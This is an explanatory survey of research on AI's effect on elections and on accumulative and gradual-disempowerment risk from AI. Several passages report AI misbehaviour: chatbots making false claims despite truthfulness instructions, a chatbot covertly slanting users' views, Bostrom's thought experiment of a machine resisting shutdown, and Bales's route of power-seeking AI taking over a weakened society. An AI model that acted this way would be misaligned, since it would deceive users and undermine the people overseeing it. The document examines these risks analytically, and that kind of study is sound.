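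Chatbots can change voters' opinions of candidates, which are usually harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, covering national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump had a smaller effect on Harris voters. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month.

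In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) warns that such persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models ‘know’". Persuasion had much smaller effects in the American presidential race, where most people had known both candidates for years, than in Canada or Poland. This suggests that familiar candidates and firm loyalties offer some protection.

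AI can now also beat skilled people at this kind of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

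Participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep reaching them.

### Why effects shrink in ordinary use

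People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics and were paid for their time, whereas people using a chatbot at home can choose to talk about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

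Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt at persuasion, with a separate group from the same study, moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

The chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. Passing mentions also had little effect, about 0.07 standard deviations even after allowing for people who never received the message.

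Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots persuade people less when they seem politically biased. A company that slanted its chatbot might therefore lose influence and customers. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatment, and the slant was so obvious that it became international news.

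These results apply to a restrained chatbot and one low-profile issue, basic income. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study. On the other hand, people should have been easy to persuade about basic income, since few Americans have firm opinions about it.

Chatbots had little opportunity to influence most Americans' votes in 2026. Only 8% of adults said they had used one for information about the election, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). If chatbots had openly argued for the same side to all of these users, and had been as persuasive as in the conversation about basic income, the total shift would have been 8% of 21 points, or about 1.7 points. That could decide a close race, but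 such a large, one-sided campaign would be hard to hide. The effect would probably also be smaller in a heated contest between familiar candidates.

A campaign can use AI to message voters directly, without waiting for them to open a chatbot. These messages compete with everything else on a voter's phone, and voters may respond worse to a sender who uses AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaigner or an AI chatbot. They reacted more negatively when the contact was meant to persuade them and when it came from AI. People may react differently to a real contact than to an imagined one.

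AI persuasion may not add much to methods that campaigns already use. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a chatbot and a video of a human advocate were about equally good at winning support for immigration. Newer models might do better than the 2024 model they tested, but a video can reach millions of people without any of them having to type a reply.

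### Invented people and false agreement

People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If 50 neighbours independently complain about a clinic, there is probably something wrong with it. If one person wrote all 50 complaints, they are no stronger evidence than a single complaint, but readers can't easily tell that they all came from the same person.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that AI "swarms" could exploit this. A swarm is a group of AI-run accounts with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal while behaving like separate people. Older bots were easy to find because they kept posting the same text. A swarm could write something different every time, join existing communities, test which messages worked and adapt within hours. Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms would create a false impression of widespread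 agreement, harass opponents into silence and fill the web with text that later AI models would learn from. They propose better detection of coordinated behaviour, stronger proof that accounts belong to people, and an international network of observers who share evidence.

They warn about what current technology makes possible, but their article includes no measurements of a swarm's effect on an election. An unauthorised experiment suggests that people would not easily notice a swarm. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. Moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them in 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as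 human ones. That result deserves little weight because they dropped plans to publish the paper after an outcry over the ethics.

Fake personas have also fooled professionals. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operation tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published them.

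A false story in a real newspaper gains some of the newspaper's credibility, which is hard to get from an anonymous account. Small newsrooms are easy targets because they need cheap articles and have few people to check a stranger's background. But the disclosure does not show how many people read the stories or believed them, and seven invented reporters are far fewer than a swarm of thousands. OpenAI could detect the operation because the operators used its service, but it could not have watched them if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

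Earlier operations suggest it is difficult to reach many people. Before the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people to run fake accounts. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and they found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. AI would make such operations far cheaper and their accounts more convincing, but most people could still scroll past them.

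### The 2026 American midterms

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

The comparison implies spending of only about $62,000 in 2024. The figure is probably so low both because there were few AI advertisements that year and because few were identified. The count for 2026 is incomplete too. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the project's researchers found AI advertisements through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, so they missed any that nobody recognised. They had identified at least 164 by early September, and 69% of these carried no notice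 of AI use. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that the share without a notice was above 70% by October.

Most of the money bought airtime and online placement, which would have cost the same for ordinary footage. AI mainly changed what campaigns could show. In Texas, a conservative group attacked the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico with AI advertisements that distorted his words and positions, as Tuquero (2026) describes in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video of someone doing or saying something they never did. It can make such a distortion seem to come from the candidate himself.

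Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won the seat. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that after heavy Republican losses across the country, the party's strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, so the losses do not prove that the advertisements failed. To measure the effect, researchers would need to show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters and compare those voters with others who saw different advertisements.

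A small effect from AI-made political content would not be surprising. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes research at Utah Valley University in which deepfakes influenced opinion about as much as real recordings. But in 59 American experiments, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found in 2020 that the average political advertisement changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point. An AI advertisement as persuasive as an ordinary one would therefore barely influence most voters, though a false one might still damage a candidate's reputation unfairly.

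Disclosure rules may slightly discourage campaigns from using AI in ads. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes research in which labels slightly lowered viewers' opinions of candidates who used AI, but many viewers did not notice the labels.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested how easily chatbots would help spread lies about the election. Its researchers asked six chatbots about common falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by non-citizens. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though Ahmed, one of the researchers, notes that they made some factual mistakes. For instance, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

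Chatbots were much worse at refusing to make images. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including an image of a person stuffing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. In a ballot-tampering scene, Runway showed ordinary letters instead of ballots, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. Most chatbots also judged the finished fakes to be authentic, sometimes including images they had made themselves.

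By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons. However, Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake presidential order that it had refused to make in April. Companies can reduce this risk when they choose to, but one company's safeguards protect voters less if a forger can switch to another tool or add a detail that the first one left out.

Bode and Groome report an audit in which chatbots were about 92% to 95% accurate on most questions about when, where and how to vote, and less accurate in Spanish. If one million people each asked one question about voting, a 5% error rate would give 50,000 of them a wrong answer. Such errors could keep people from voting even if nobody intended to deceive them.

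### The elections of 2024

Similar fears preceded the elections of 2024, a year in which countries with about half the world's population voted. A review by the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI disinformation campaigns in the British, French and European Parliament elections. Calcalist reports that these mostly reached small groups who already agreed with the message, and that the institute found no measurable effect on the American result either. The Social Science Research Council also concluded that generative AI had not changed the outcomes of American elections.

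Preparation may partly explain the absence of AI harm in 2024. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* cites experts who credit new laws and company rules, such as OpenAI's ban on using its tools for political campaigns. Researchers may also have missed a lot. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, notes that researchers had catalogued just under 500 examples going back to 2017, far from a representative sample, and that platforms did not release usable data on which political content involved AI.

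Much of the AI content of 2024 was not meant to fool anyone. In Indonesia, the Golkar party published an AI-made video of the former dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates, although it was well known that he had died in 2008. NPR (2024) quotes an expert who saw a danger other than deception: amid so much dubious material, "people just started to give up".

### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the most serious case. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate few had expected to do well, won the first round of the country's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, two days before the final round. The court's decision mentioned the undisclosed use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", as well as campaign money from undeclared sources.

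That wording makes AI sound more important than the published evidence suggests. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, influencers who promoted Georgescu without saying that anyone had paid them, and a candidate who had declared no campaign spending. TikTok's ranking algorithm, a narrow AI system, helped spread the videos, but the documents contained little about deepfakes or AI-written posts. Romanian journalists later reported that a governing party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns, so the plot may not have been purely foreign.

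Romania was destabilised, at least for some months, because an election that a court has to cancel has not worked reliably. The country repeated the vote in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won. The cancellation itself did harm, since many Romanians thought the court had stolen their votes. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not cancel an election on the basis of secret intelligence alone. A government can end up in this position with little AI-made content if the result is surprising, a platform cannot explain how a candidate became popular, and a court believes the vote was manipulated.

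### Supply and demand

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make the best-known sceptical argument, which is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone could read, yet most people see few of them because they prefer mainstream news or no news at all. A small group, usually with strong political views or little trust in institutions, does most of the reading of false stories, and it would have no more time to read them if there were ten times as many.

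Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better fakes would make misinformation much more effective, because crude fakes already work on people who want to believe them and a real photograph with a false caption costs nothing to make. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly describes extra election content as "another drop in the ocean", though it says AI content could matter more where people have few other sources.

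The results of the 2024 and 2026 elections fit this argument well. The argument is most convincing for articles and images, which people have to choose to look at. It is less convincing for persuasive conversation, because someone who would never read propaganda might ask a chatbot a sincere question. Demand for answers is very high, and a slanted answer can satisfy it. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this danger is small for now, but it would grow if people began to rely on chatbots for political advice.

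Fake personas could also change demand. People may avoid an extreme opinion because they think nobody respectable holds it, and hundreds of friendly accounts in a local group could make it seem normal. Schroeder and colleagues worry more about this slow change in what seems normal than about any single false story. Their concern is reasonable, but so far they have much less evidence for it than the sceptics have for their view.

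A national average can also hide serious harm. A false story that only 1,000 people believe will not change a presidential election, but it could still lead to threats against an election worker. Local elections are also more vulnerable, because a few dozen votes may decide them and there may be no newspaper checking the claims.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them, because their existence helps dishonest people dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

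A voter might think there is a 20% chance that the mayor took a bribe. If the mayor did, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will appear. If the mayor is innocent, there is only a 1% chance that a fake video will appear, because fakes are hard to make. Seeing a video should then raise the voter's estimate to about 93%. If AI makes fakes so easy that the 1% chance rises to 10%, the same video should raise the estimate only to about 56%. The voter has reasoned correctly in both cases, but the video is much weaker evidence in the second, even if it is genuine.

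Politicians have already tried to dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had created a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at an airport near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed it, so the claim was easy to disprove. It would be much harder to disprove such a claim about a recording of a private meeting, where there may be only one camera and no independent witness.

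Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation regained some support if people had read about the scandal, but not if they had seen it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before AI could produce convincing video cheaply, so video may no longer offer the same protection. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry about this loss of trust in real material.

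Advice to doubt every image protects people from fakes, but it also helps guilty politicians dismiss real evidence. It is better to teach people which sources to trust, or to attach reliable records of where a recording came from. But the technical tools are still inadequate. The Brennan Center found that chatbots failed to recognise AI-made images even after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools.

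The dividend would become destabilising if it affected the institutions that settle disputes. Courts have some protection because, unlike a voter who sees a clip the night before an election, they can question whoever made a recording and examine the original file.

### Institutions that relied on effort

Many institutions read everything the public sends them. This works because writing takes effort. The effort behind a ten-page objection to a planning application shows that somebody cares, and it keeps the number of objections manageable. AI can write the ten pages in seconds, so they no longer show how much anyone cares, but an official may still need an hour to read them.

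A lack of demand for AI-made content doesn't protect an office that must consider every submission, because officials can't ignore letters the way readers can ignore a false news story. Whether the letters are accurate makes little difference, since a thousand slightly different ones would fill an official's week either way.

Academic research provides an example. In November 2026, the public list of submissions for the 2027 meeting of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 papers. Each of the two previous meetings received about 800. The programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

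The committee adopted experimental rules for the 2027 meeting. No author may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and named, so a careless paper can harm its authors' reputations, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The number of papers doubled despite the limit, which suggests that most of the growth did not come from a few people each submitting dozens of papers.

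Some of this growth is probably good. AI systems solved several famous problems in the field in 2026, and a conference exists to publish such results. But with twice as many papers and the same reviewers, each paper gets half as much review time, and a mistake in a proof can take days to find. Universities face a similar problem when they judge researchers by their written work. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by theory professors that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them.

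Governments are also vulnerable to fake public comments. In 2017 America's Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million in the names of real people, most of whom had not agreed. None of this required a language model. Investigators could spot many of the fakes because they repeated the same text or used invented names. A language model would remove the first clue by wording each comment differently.

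Officials already struggle to tell AI-written letters from real ones. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. Letters from voters help legislators learn what their districts want, so a lobbyist with a language model could mislead them about what voters want or cause them to stop reading letters altogether, which would most hurt people who cannot afford a lobbyist.

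An institution can defend itself by making submission harder again, as STOC has done with its videos and limits. It could also charge a fee, ask for proof of identity or require people to appear in person. It could use AI to sort and summarise what arrives, though people would then write for the machine and nobody might read the original. A benefits office cannot limit a claimant to five appeals as easily as a conference can turn away a sixth paper, and demanding a video or a fee would shut out some of the people the appeals exist to protect.

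## Could smaller disruptions add up to a collapse?

Some researchers think that smaller harms from AI could compound until society collapses, without any single system seizing control. None of the harms described so far has brought down a country by itself, but several at once could do more damage than they would separately. For example, a benefits office with a backlog of AI-written appeals can usually catch up, but this would be much harder if a cyber attack had shut down its computers in the same month and thousands of local people had just lost their jobs.

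### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Most of the literature describes decisive risk, in which one extremely capable system does enormous damage in a short time. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine far more intelligent than people whose only goal is to make paperclips. It stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and eventually turns everything within reach into paperclips, including human bodies.

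Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller AI-caused harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

Her argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A disturbance, such as a software fault in a bank's AI model, spreads to organisations that rely on the bank. The effects then amplify each other, for instance when one AI system takes another's mistakes as input and adds its own. Eventually the whole system may reach a critical threshold, where even a small disturbance can cause a large, sudden change. A superintelligent machine could spread disruption almost everywhere by itself, but in the accumulative version many AI systems each damage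 a few parts of society, and the damage combines where those parts depend on each other.

Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that her argument does not depend on whether the AI is general. The narrower systems she mentions there have "extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains", far beyond those of a faulty benefits algorithm. But her reasoning also seems to apply to weaker systems, since the harms that accumulate can start small. If so, AI could cause the worst outcomes without AGI, which is a much stronger claim than that it could cause unemployment or disrupt an election.

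### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with an imaginary world in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

| Harm | What has happened by 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible | Agreement on basic facts |
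| Insecurity | Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs | Essential services |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do | Trust in government |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy | Incomes, markets and international cooperation |
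| Rights infringement | AI profiling treats people unfairly, and many are afraid to complain | Public criticism of mistakes |

Several of these harms reinforce themselves. People fooled once by propaganda become easier to fool again. When citizens resist surveillance, governments respond by watching them more closely. Automated trading systems react to each other's sales and deepen market falls.

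The final trigger in the scenario is an AI-driven cyber attack that hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already destabilised by AI manipulation, collapse, and the losses lead to protests and riots. After years of disinformation, people are too divided and distrustful for governments to restore order easily. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make only minor errors, make serious ones as conditions change. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that society might never recover from this.

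The trigger is the weakest part of the story. According to the theory, a modest shock could bring down a society that earlier harms have weakened, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A better test would be a shock that societies normally survive. On 28 April 2025, for example, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Most people had it back by the next morning, and public order held. A collapse would be accumulative if a similar blackout some years later led to bank failures and riots because AI had weakened the country in the meantime.

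The world of 2040 also has more powerful AI than the footnote suggests. New jobs have failed to appear because AI systems maintain and improve themselves, and even handle their own creative development. Such systems would be close to AGI, if not beyond it. The economic conditions in the storm are also very far from those in America in late 2026, when unemployment was about 4%.

### Why the same shocks can fade or spread

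A small example shows why a society's condition can matter more than the size of the shock. Suppose ten organisations in a country, including a hospital, a payments company and a water supplier, stop working in the same week. Five others rely on each of them. If each of those five has a 10% chance of failing as a result, every failure causes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 further failures on average. The first ten lead to five more, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the crisis soon fades.

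Now suppose that earlier attacks and budget cuts have worn down everyone's backup systems, so the chance of failure is 18% or 22%.

| Chance that each dependent organisation fails | Further failures caused by each failure | New failures in the fifth round | New failures in the tenth round | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Almost none | 20 |
| 18% | 0.9 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 100 |
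| 22% | 1.1 | 16.1 | 25.9 | Keeps growing until few organisations are left to fail |

Every row starts with ten failures. If each failure causes r others on average and r is below one, n initial failures lead to a total of n/(1 − r). Doubling the initial failures therefore only doubles the total, from 20 to 40 in the first row. Raising the chance of failure from 10% to 18% multiplies the total by five, and raising it above 20% removes the limit. Harms that wear down a society's backups may thus be more dangerous than dramatic harms that leave the backups intact.

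A country could also cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Even when each failure causes 1.1 others on average, a crisis that starts with one failure has about a 78% chance of dying out by luck. A government might watch several small crises fade and conclude that the country was safe. If ten organisations failed at once, the chance of the crisis dying out would be only about 9%.

In real societies, the average changes as people respond. Repair crews and emergency loans lower it, and exhausted staff raise it. In 2020, epidemiologists tracked a very similar average, the number of people each person with Covid-19 infected, and many countries used lockdowns to push it below one.

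Nobody has measured an equivalent number for failing institutions. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds using risk assessments, historical trends and expert judgement, but leaves the values to later work. Without them, the accumulative hypothesis is very hard to refute, since a calm decade could mean either that society is resilient or that hidden damage is building up. In reply to a related objection, she argues that the theory's complexity is an advantage because it encourages detailed monitoring. Monitoring would help, but officials would also need thresholds to tell which readings are dangerous.

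Slower recovery is one possible warning sign. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2009 that many complex systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If hospitals took longer to recover from each new cyber attack, even though the attacks were no worse, that would be evidence of accumulating weakness.

Past crises are a rougher test of whether disruptions could add up to a collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected. Her example is Covid-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, because nearly all governments went on collecting taxes and paying their employees, and the international connections that spread the virus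 also helped to distribute vaccines. Many countries had not fully recovered when they faced high inflation and an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Other combinations of shocks have destroyed states. The German and Austro-Hungarian empires fell in late 1918, after four years of war and during an influenza pandemic that killed tens of millions. Britain and France suffered the same war and pandemic, but their institutions survived. These cases support the idea that several shocks can bring down a weakened state, but give much less support to the claim that the damage would be worldwide and permanent.

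### Polycrisis as a threat model

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales offers a more careful version of the argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to cause more harm than they would separately. A threat model describes one way something could go badly wrong, without predicting that it will. Bales compares this to NASA studying how a space mission might fail.

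Bales divides the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact and become much worse, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Critics can therefore accept some of these claims and reject others, which is harder to do with a single story like the perfect storm.

He assumes that no country or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. He also assumes that AI plays a central role in the economy and matches or outperforms people at many tasks. The starting point is therefore a world with powerful AI but not necessarily AGI.

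The most useful part of the paper explains how some harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with all the others:

- Unemployment and inequality can turn people against the state, especially if ambitious people who cannot join the elite start to lead the discontented.
- Repeated attacks and accidents use up money and skilled staff. At the worst points of the pandemic, Britain's health service had little capacity left for anything else.
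- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power may have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong and what to do about it.

In the example of the ten organisations, all four would raise the chance that one failure causes another. This argument is more convincing than the perfect storm because it doesn't require a particular series of disasters. A country with angry citizens, tired officials and no agreed facts would handle almost any emergency badly.

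The evidence that AI is having this effect is still thin. There is little sign that AI-made content changed the results of elections in 2024 and 2026, and the job losses so far are concentrated among young people in certain occupations. The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 cost England's health service £92 million, but that was less than a thousandth of its annual budget. Bales also deliberately focuses on cases where things go wrong. He acknowledges that AI might help cyber defenders more than attackers, and that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms.

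Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe, and calls all of them speculative. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. Competition could lead organisations to hand most important decisions to AI, until nobody was really in charge. A weakened society could also be less able to stop power-seeking AI systems from taking over. Bales drops his opening assumptions here, and the last two routes require AI that is close to AGI or beyond it. He therefore makes a reasonable case that interacting harms could destabilise a country before AGI exists, but a much weaker case that they could cause a permanent global catastrophe by then.

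### Institutions that no longer need people

People might also lose control of their future without a trigger or a visible collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. People exert some control deliberately, by voting and shopping, but they also have influence because firms need workers, armies need soldiers and ideas need believers. If AI could fill these roles better or more cheaply, that influence would fade, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

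Firms currently make what people want because people earn money and spend it. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. If machines did most of the work, wages would shrink. Firms would then have less reason to produce for ordinary households, unless governments redistributed income on a huge scale. More of the economy might consist of AI-run businesses trading with each other. Total output could still grow quickly, which would make the problem easy to miss.

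Governments depend on citizens for taxes and for staff, including police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which relies mainly on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to please taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a shift to this kind of income.

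Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers also lost the people who could spread it. AI could keep producing and spreading ideas that harm people, because it would not need human believers. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the data used to train later models, and users found that a few lines of text could make another company's model behave the same way.

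Fixing one of these systems may weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Competition also makes the process hard to stop, because a firm or country that insists on human decisions may lose to a rival that lets AI decide faster.

The severity scale used for other harms would not capture much of this. Courts might work quickly, crime might fall and public finances might look excellent while voters gradually lost influence over what the government did.

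### How much of this requires AGI?

Full gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect the main cause to be machines that outcompete people "in almost all societal functions", including work, decision-making, art and companionship. This requirement is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", and he expects this protection to disappear once AI can do everything people can. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also begins its model of gradual loss of control with AI with general capabilities.

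The paper's chart of future wages makes the same assumption. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham traces it to Korinek and Suh's scenario of AGI in 20 years. Wages hold up in their business-as-usual scenario because some tasks are always too complex to automate. But Nottingham concedes that high pay for those tasks would give firms a strong reason to automate them too.

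*What will remain for people to do*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives three reasons why even AGI might leave people with some work. It may make economic sense to use machines where their advantage is greatest and leave other tasks to people, customers may prefer a human for some services, and people may insist that a human makes moral decisions. But these jobs would preserve people's political influence only if there were enough of them, because a government that needed only judges and a few thousand carers could still ignore everyone else.

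Some of the process could begin before AGI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills that they think machines will soon replace, and the students now avoiding computer science may be an early example. At this stage, though, people could still reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. If a town relied on AI to run its water supply, its residents would still be in control if they could vote out the water board and engineers could operate the pumps by hand.

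In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power, even after AGI. If AI obeyed its owners, they would keep their wealth and influence, so the likely result would be rule by a few people. Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment despite obedient AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Even if this is right, other citizens could still lose their influence to the owners. Davidson also argues that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. This is a good reason for optimism about the early stages, when governments and firms would still need most people, but a weaker one later, when the people worst affected would have the least power to change anything.

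### Opposition and the "social singularity"

People who are losing their jobs and influence may resist. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes harm worse, with society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, conflict or adaptation. He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did the same in the Swing riots. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

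Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union's labour protections and welfare systems might absorb job losses better than America's, and the Chinese government could control AI use more tightly. This is a good objection to the prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", although competition between countries could reduce these differences.

The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and stop it. But nobody repairs anything in the perfect storm scenario, and Kulveit and colleagues write far more about why resistance might fail than about how it might succeed. Neither account compares the strength of the forces that cause harm with the strength of those that contain it, although the outcome depends on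 which are stronger.

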